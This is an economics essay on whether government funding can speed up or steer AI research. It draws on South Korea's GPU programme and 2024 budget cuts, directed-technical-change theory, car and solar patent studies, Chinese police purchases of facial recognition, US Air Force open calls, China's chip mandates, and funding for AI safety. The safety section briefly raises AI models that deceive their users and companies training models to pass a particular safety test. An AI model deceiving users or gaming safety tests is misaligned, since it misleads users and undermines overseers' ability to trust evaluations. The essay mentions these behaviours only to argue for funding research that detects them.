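The ministry could make its next programme much easier to evaluate by using a lottery to choose between GPU applicants with nearly equal scores, then testing all of them on the same private benchmark a year later. This would cost almost nothing, and rejected applicants would have less reason to feel stigmatized. It would work for grants to dozens of university laboratories and start-ups, but not for a single national venture with 10,000 GPUs.

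### The 2024 cuts as a test

The research cuts of 2024 might provide the comparison group that the contest lacks. Yoon's government cut funding to many laboratories at once as part of a general effort to reduce waste in research, not because Korean AI had become less promising. If some laboratories lost much more than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects, economists could compare how the two groups fared afterward.

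Suppose one group of AI laboratories lost 30 percent of its public funding and a similar group lost 10 percent. If the first group later published 8 percent fewer papers and the second 3 percent fewer, the extra 20-point cut would have reduced output by about 5 percent. Researchers could make the same comparison for the number of doctoral students, or for software and models that other developers use. They should compare AI laboratories only with each other, because the boom after ChatGPT brought these laboratories private money and students that a physics laboratory would not have received.

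The method fails if officials protected the best laboratories. In that case the hardest-hit group would have done worse even without the cuts, and the estimate of the money's value would be too high. A cut of the same percentage to every project of a certain type would provide better evidence than one based on reviewers' opinions.

The cuts were also short-lived. The research budget returned to about 29.6 trillion won in 2025 and rose to 35.5 trillion in 2026, so many laboratories may have got through by delaying equipment purchases or hiring fewer students. Some of the damage could take years to appear. A student who chose medicine over a doctorate in computer science in 2024 would have finished the doctorate around 2029, and later budget increases can't quickly replace that graduate.

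University researchers and public institutes depend on research grants much more than LG or SK Telecom do. A good study of the cuts would therefore help officials decide how much to spend on laboratories and students, but it would be little help in deciding whether to buy 10,000 GPUs for a national model.

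## Can public funding steer the kind of AI that gets built?

A government that can do little to speed up AI as a whole may still influence the kinds of AI that companies build. The economic theory of directed technical change seeks to explain why research goes to one kind of technology and not another. Daron Acemoglu of MIT developed much of the theory, and *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied it to clean and dirty energy.

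In their model, researchers work on whichever technology would be more profitable. A technology is more profitable when it has a larger market or sells at a higher price. Existing knowledge also matters, because researchers improve on what others have built. If customers can easily replace one technology with another, the better one takes most of the market and then attracts most of the research. If customers need both, as AI developers need both chips and electricity, the scarcer one becomes expensive, and its high price attracts research without government support.

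### How an early lead builds on itself

Suppose that large general-purpose models and small specialised ones could do the same job, but the general models have a quality of 100 and the specialised ones 50. If all researchers work on one kind for a year, its quality rises by 10 percent. A research team earns 1 million won a year for each point of quality, so it can earn 100 million won from general models but 50 million from specialised ones. Every team therefore chooses general models, and the gap in quality grows.

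A government that preferred specialised models could pay each team slightly more than 50 million won to switch. The payment could shrink each year as the specialised models improved, and stop after eight years, when they would be more profitable. The total cost would be about 230 million won per team. A large buyer could have the same effect by ordering enough specialised models to make up the difference in profit.

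| Policy | General models | Specialised models | What researchers choose next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy for eight years | 214 | 50 | General |
| Subsidy for five years | 100 | 81 | General |
| Subsidy for eight years | 100 | 107 | Specialised |
| Five-year delay, then subsidy for eight years | 161 | 107 | General |

If a government stops funding after five years, it gets better specialised models, but researchers go back to general ones. If it waits five years before starting, it must pay for 13 years instead of eight, and the cost per team rises to about 870 million won. Acemoglu and colleagues reach similar conclusions about energy. Temporary support can permanently redirect research when two technologies are close substitutes, although delay raises the cost. The support may have to be permanent if they are weaker substitutes.

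The example assumes that one government can influence every researcher. If researchers abroad instead keep improving general models by 10 percent a year, while researchers at home improve specialised ones at the same rate, general models stay twice as good and the government can never end the subsidy. This is a serious problem for South Korea, which has a small share of the world's AI researchers, but less of a problem for China.

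### Cars and solar panels

Economists have tested the theory most thoroughly on energy. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study showing that manufacturers made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices rose. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews many such studies and finds ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices.

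The car industry provides some of the best evidence. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) examined patents from 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. It classed electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and internal combustion engines as dirty. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and a tax rise in Germany matters more to a carmaker with many German customers. The paper therefore uses a separate fuel price for each firm, based on the countries where it had sought patents before 1986.

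When a firm's fuel price was 10 percent higher, it filed about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology they had patented before. Those with 10 percent more past clean patents filed about 3 percent more new clean ones, and those with 10 percent more past dirty patents filed between 5 and 6 percent more new dirty ones. Because the stock of dirty patents was much larger, this tendency favoured dirty engines. In a simulation, clean knowledge overtook dirty knowledge well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, but by 2020 if they rose permanently by 40 percent.

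Public research money had no detectable effect on clean patents. The estimate is precise enough to make it unlikely that 10 percent more funding would have changed the number of clean patents by more than about half a percent in the short run. The money did slightly affect what Aghion and colleagues call "grey" patents, which make petrol and diesel engines more efficient. They point out that most of the funding was for energy efficiency. Governments therefore seem to have got roughly the kind of research they funded, though it may not have been the kind that would eventually replace the petrol engine.

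Subsidies for solar power in China had a larger effect. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026) compared each Chinese city that introduced solar subsidies between 2004 and 2020 with a weighted mix of other cities that had followed a similar path beforehand. Subsidies for production and innovation worked better than subsidies for demand. After allowing for business that firms took from rivals elsewhere, the team estimated that the local effects account for 40 to 50 percent of the national changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues. The benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded the cost by 65 percent, even without counting the environmental benefits, and subsidies for innovation gave the best value.

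But Beijing did not plan this success from the start. According to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, the industry grew until 2009 by exporting, with help from local governments, while many European governments were subsidising the installation of solar panels. When they withdrew those subsidies after the financial crisis, China's central government created a home market to save an industry that was already large. European taxpayers thus helped direct Chinese research by creating a market for solar panels.

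Solar power was also an easier target than AI. Everyone agreed that a better panel was one that produced cheaper electricity, and the basic technology was decades old. An official who wants better AI has to choose between technologies that do different things and may be obsolete within a few years.

### Police demand for facial recognition

China's purchases of facial recognition are the best evidence that a state can steer AI in particular. The police wanted the technology partly to control unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether unrest led to purchases, whether the purchases reduced unrest, and whether the suppliers then developed more software.

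Researchers used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched these to police contracts with facial-recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) was one standard deviation higher, the local police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

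A growing city might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to estimate how unrest affects software purchases. Weather affects whether people gather in the streets but should have little direct effect on those purchases. The researchers predicted local unrest from 18 weather measures, such as thunder and rain, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. However, their method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different divisions was 0.24, so the true effect is probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.4.

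Beraja and colleagues tested whether the technology worked by studying unrest when the weather favoured it. The weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller in prefectures where the police had bought one standard deviation more AI. AI bought by other public bodies had no clear effect, so the result does not just reflect well-run cities that readily adopt new technology. But the police chose where to buy AI, and they may have introduced other controls in the same places. The main estimate is also only weakly significant, although it becomes stronger when Beraja and colleagues adjust for differences in population.

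Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had released about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers and three or four for governments. Such firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that had won contracts from other public bodies.

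Police contracts led to about ten more products than contracts from bodies such as hospitals and schools in places with similar levels of unrest. When Beraja and colleagues adjust for firm size and contract value, the difference falls to four products and could easily be due to chance. Their other checks mostly support a larger effect. The adjustment may also go too far, because police demand helps firms partly through valuable contracts.

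The police created a large market for facial-recognition AI, and research in that field grew, as the theory predicts. It is unknown whether this growth came at the expense of other kinds of AI. Software releases did not fall at facial-recognition firms without contracts, but Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine AI outside facial recognition. Engineers who improved police cameras might otherwise have worked on language models, in which China had fallen behind by 2022. In their earlier study of police data, Beraja and colleagues warned that a surveillance state's demand could distort innovation in this way.

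Effective steering does not necessarily benefit the public. If these estimates are right, Chinese citizens paid for technology that made it harder for them to protest, and the industry's resulting growth gave officials another reason to keep buying the technology.

### Open calls and topics set by officials

Unlike the Chinese police, officials who fund research often do not know what they want to buy, as a US Air Force programme for small companies illustrates. The Air Force traditionally announced very specific topics, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added an open competition, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

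In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches while they ran side by side. Three evaluators scored each application in the same way for both competitions. As in Howell's study of energy grants, the researchers compared companies just above the award cut-off with those just below it. The main sample covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before.

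| Effect of winning, in percentage points | Open competition | Specific topics |
|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the programme | +11.4 | No gain |
| Venture capital investment | +12 | No gain |
| At least one patent | +8.9 | No gain |

These effects are large relative to the sample averages. For example, only about 7 percent of companies in the sample raised venture capital. Winning an award on a specific topic mainly made a company more likely to win another award from the same programme. Howell and colleagues see this as a sign of lock-in, because the programme was supposed to help companies move on to larger contracts or private customers.

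Howell and colleagues think the open competition worked because companies knew about technologies that the Air Force did not. Many could adapt a product they were already developing for private customers. The competition also attracted younger companies, including some from Silicon Valley, but this does not seem to explain its success. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied for specific topics, and when a topic was less specific than usual, winning it did lead to more patents.

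The results come from small companies close to the cut-off, and Howell and colleagues followed them only until early 2023. Open calls may work less well for a technology with no private market, such as a nuclear submarine. They also give officials less control. The Air Force decided who the customer would be but left the choice of technology to the companies. A ministry that wants a particular kind of AI can similarly describe the problem it needs to solve, such as finding faults in a chip factory, and let applicants choose the method.

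### The 2017 plan's research list

China's State Council tried to choose the methods of AI research in its 2017 plan. The plan, in DigiChina's translation, lists eight areas of basic theory and eight key technologies. Four ideas appear repeatedly. Swarm intelligence meant combining the knowledge of huge numbers of people and machines over the internet. Brain-inspired intelligence meant algorithms and chips that imitate the brain. Cross-media intelligence meant combining images, sound and text, and hybrid intelligence meant keeping people involved in a machine's decisions. The council also listed virtual reality, self-driving vehicles and quantum computing for AI.

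Natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models, was listed last among the eight technologies, though the order may not have been a ranking. The council still put language understanding at the centre of its research on "big data intelligence" and wanted systems that could understand and generate text in many languages and subjects. It also called for research on unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that people have not labelled. Modern language models depend heavily on a form of this. But the council described the route to better language systems in terms of grammar, concepts and meaning, and did not single out training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, which turned out to matter most.

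Hardly anyone else predicted this in July 2017, just a month after Google researchers published the transformer. Over the next few years, American companies discovered that larger models kept getting better. They were free to pursue that finding because nobody had directed them to work on swarm intelligence.

The other priorities had mixed results. Cross-media intelligence looks like a good choice, since leading models can now process images and sound as well as text, though this ability came largely from extending language models rather than from a separate theory of cross-media reasoning. Hybrid intelligence is so broad that almost any chatbot could count as an example. Brain-inspired chips and quantum computers have so far contributed little to the leading models, which run on GPUs and similar chips. The council's idea of swarm intelligence, which depended on large numbers of people working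 together online, has little in common with how companies build AI today.

The mistake probably did little harm. The science ministry's first call for AI projects spread a modest sum over 16 tasks, whereas Japan's Fifth Generation project had depended on logic programming alone. The State Council also told officials to support original research "where there is no consensus" and to let scientists explore freely. Private companies could ignore the list, as DeepSeek and Moonshot evidently did.

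ChatGPT influenced the direction of Chinese research much more than the plan's list did. Chinese companies rushed into language models after its release because they had seen that the technology worked and that people would use it, which raised the profit they could expect. The comparison is not quite fair, because copying an existing product is easier than inventing one. But together with the police contracts, it suggests that Chinese AI firms respond more to customers than to official lists of promising ideas.

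### Domestic chips

Chinese officials have been more forceful about chips. Arcesati reports that they are giving data centres incentives to switch from American to Chinese chips. The draft plan for a national computing network would go further by setting an 80 percent quota for Chinese technology. In the theory's terms, such a mandate enlarges the market for Chinese chips, which makes research on them more profitable. It also gives engineers experience with the chips and encourages programmers to write software for them, so an early advantage could grow.

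AI developers bear much of the cost. If a Chinese chip delivers 60 percent as much computing per yuan as the best foreign one, a developer with a fixed budget gets 40 percent less compute by buying Chinese chips. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so this shortfall amounts to a delay of about four months (ln(1/0.6)/ln 5, or 0.32 years). The delay shrinks only if Chinese chips improve faster than foreign ones.

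Arcesati thinks officials are trying to limit this drawback by allowing some foreign chips for the most advanced work while Huawei and other Chinese companies catch up. As with the temporary subsidy in the example above, nobody knows when the support could end, because foreign chipmakers will keep improving their products too.

It is hard to say how much Chinese policy has contributed to Chinese suppliers' growing share of the home market, because American export controls have pushed buyers in the same direction. An export ban removes the best foreign chips whether or not a Chinese substitute is ready, whereas Beijing can relax its own mandate if developers fall too far behind. Chinese leaders showed little enthusiasm when the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to some Chinese customers, which suggests that they value a Chinese chip industry more than a few months of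 faster AI development.

### Applications, robots and industrial models

With AI Plus, China is also trying to steer AI development through demand. Wider use of AI in factories, mines and hospitals should make it more profitable to develop AI for them. Arcesati contrasts this focus on practical uses with American companies' pursuit of superintelligence. The contrast is only partial, since Moonshot and DeepSeek are also trying to build the most capable general-purpose models they can.

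Robots have been a priority for longer. In 2017 the State Council wanted Chinese industrial and service robots to enter world markets, and it listed special robots for space, the sea and the polar regions. Planners now expect to invest heavily in humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Mandates and purchases can increase the number of robots, but local officials may buy them to meet a target when a simpler machine would do. Arcesati suggests judging the policy by output per worker in each industry instead of by the number of robots in use. That would be a better test, though it would take longer and other changes in the economy would affect the result.

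South Korea's government has responded to technological change at least as much as it has steered it. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the national foundation model project was originally intended to develop a frontier model. By October 2026, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon was describing its purpose as spreading AI through industry and the public sector, as well as developing a world-class model. He wanted its models to approach the open ones that developers use worldwide. The separate frontier project would address cybersecurity threats and previously unsolved problems.

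The turn towards industry makes economic sense. South Korean research can hardly change the direction of general-purpose AI, because so much of the work happens abroad. But South Korea has large makers of chips, cars and ships, which could supply data and buy the results. An industrial model also competes with foreign models only in its own field, so a South Korean team needs a smaller lead in knowledge to profit.

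The ministry has already steered companies somewhat through its scoring of the contest. It gave more weight to usability in the August round that eliminated Motif. Companies that expect the same criteria in the third round will presumably put more effort into products and customers. If the ministry wants industrial models, it could test the models on real tasks in factories and let the factories' engineers judge the results. Open competitions for particular industrial problems would also let smaller companies take part.

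### Can money favour safety?

Governments could also try to steer AI research towards safety. Differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in an early form in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A country may be unable to stop others from building dangerous AI, but it can still help good methods for testing and controlling AI arrive first.

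Governments have announced only small sums for AI safety. In April 2023 Britain promised an initial £100 million to a taskforce that later became its AI Safety Institute. In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million for a similar institute, about 2 percent of a C$2.4 billion AI package. Safety is not among the four main headings in the South Korean science ministry's 2027 AI budget, although some safety research may fall within them. In 2017 China's State Council called for tools to test the security of algorithms and for AI that people could interpret more easily, but gave no figure for either.

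A small field is easier to influence. If the world spends $500 million a year on AI safety research, another $500 million would double that. The increase would be less than 0.1 percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. As in other fields, some of the money would at first go into higher pay, but funding doctoral students and giving universities access to compute would help over time.

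A more fundamental objection is that safety research can also make AI more capable or useful. Researchers interested in safety helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. This method made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers but also much more helpful, which contributed to the commercial boom. If a project brings a safety method forward by six months and more dangerous AI forward by two, society gains four months to prepare, but it loses four months if those numbers are reversed.

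Grey patents in the car industry cover technology such as more efficient petrol engines, which pollute less per kilometre but also make petrol cars more attractive, so total pollution may fall or rise. Similarly, a method that prevents half of an AI agent's serious mistakes could lead companies to use agents for much riskier work. Public research money in the car industry mostly supported grey technology, and AI safety funding could easily end up supporting similar work, because companies are keen to help with research that improves their products.

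However, the objection applies mainly to research that companies would fund anyway. Governments can get more for their money by funding research with less commercial value, such as tests for dangerous abilities, ways to detect whether a model is deceiving its users, and studies of how safety measures fail. Some of this research will still help developers build more capable AI. But tests that reveal a danger before a company releases a model probably improve safety more than capability, especially if someone has the authority to act on the results.

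Governments could also fund a different kind of AI, designed from the start to be easier to understand. This would be much harder because the leading companies have spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars on large neural networks, and a new approach would begin far behind. As in the example with foreign researchers, a subsidy might have to continue indefinitely unless other large countries joined in.

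### Grants, purchases and rules

Governments have other ways to steer research, and some may work better than grants. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the best climate policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies. The tax reduces pollution now, while the subsidies help clean technology improve. The tax alone would have to be so high that it would damage the economy unnecessarily. By the same reasoning, a government could restrict dangerous uses of AI now while funding research on safer systems.

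The evidence from cars favours changing what is profitable. A higher fuel price affected every company that sold cars in a country, including those that would never have applied for a research grant. It also left them free to choose between electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. The Air Force's open competitions had the same advantage over its specific topics. A close equivalent for AI would be to make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, giving each a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it. But this works only if courts can trace the harm to a particular system and the company can afford to pay, and these conditions may not hold in a very large disaster.

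It is less certain that direct rules steer innovation. Aghion and colleagues found no clear effect of limits on exhaust emissions on the number of clean patents, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. Carmakers could also meet such limits by improving petrol engines. Similarly, a rule that requires AI companies to pass a particular safety test may lead them to train their models for the test. Governments also tend to relax rules when they fear falling behind, as China did with its draft rules on generative AI in 2023.

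Buying AI influences only companies that want the government's business, but the police contracts suggest that purchases can still change a whole field. A health ministry that paid more for AI whose errors doctors could easily detect would make such systems more profitable to develop. Buying this way requires officials who can tell good products from bad ones. It works best where the state is a major customer, as in policing, defence and health care, because a government that accounts for 1 percent of a company's sales will have little influence over its main product.

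Rules can redirect far more money than most governments could spend themselves. If the United States required Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to spend the equivalent of 1 percent of their planned 2026 investment on safety research, the total would be over $7 billion, about as much as South Korea's science ministry will spend on all its AI programmes in 2027. The companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary product testing as safety research, so the government would need its own researchers who understood the work well enough to object.
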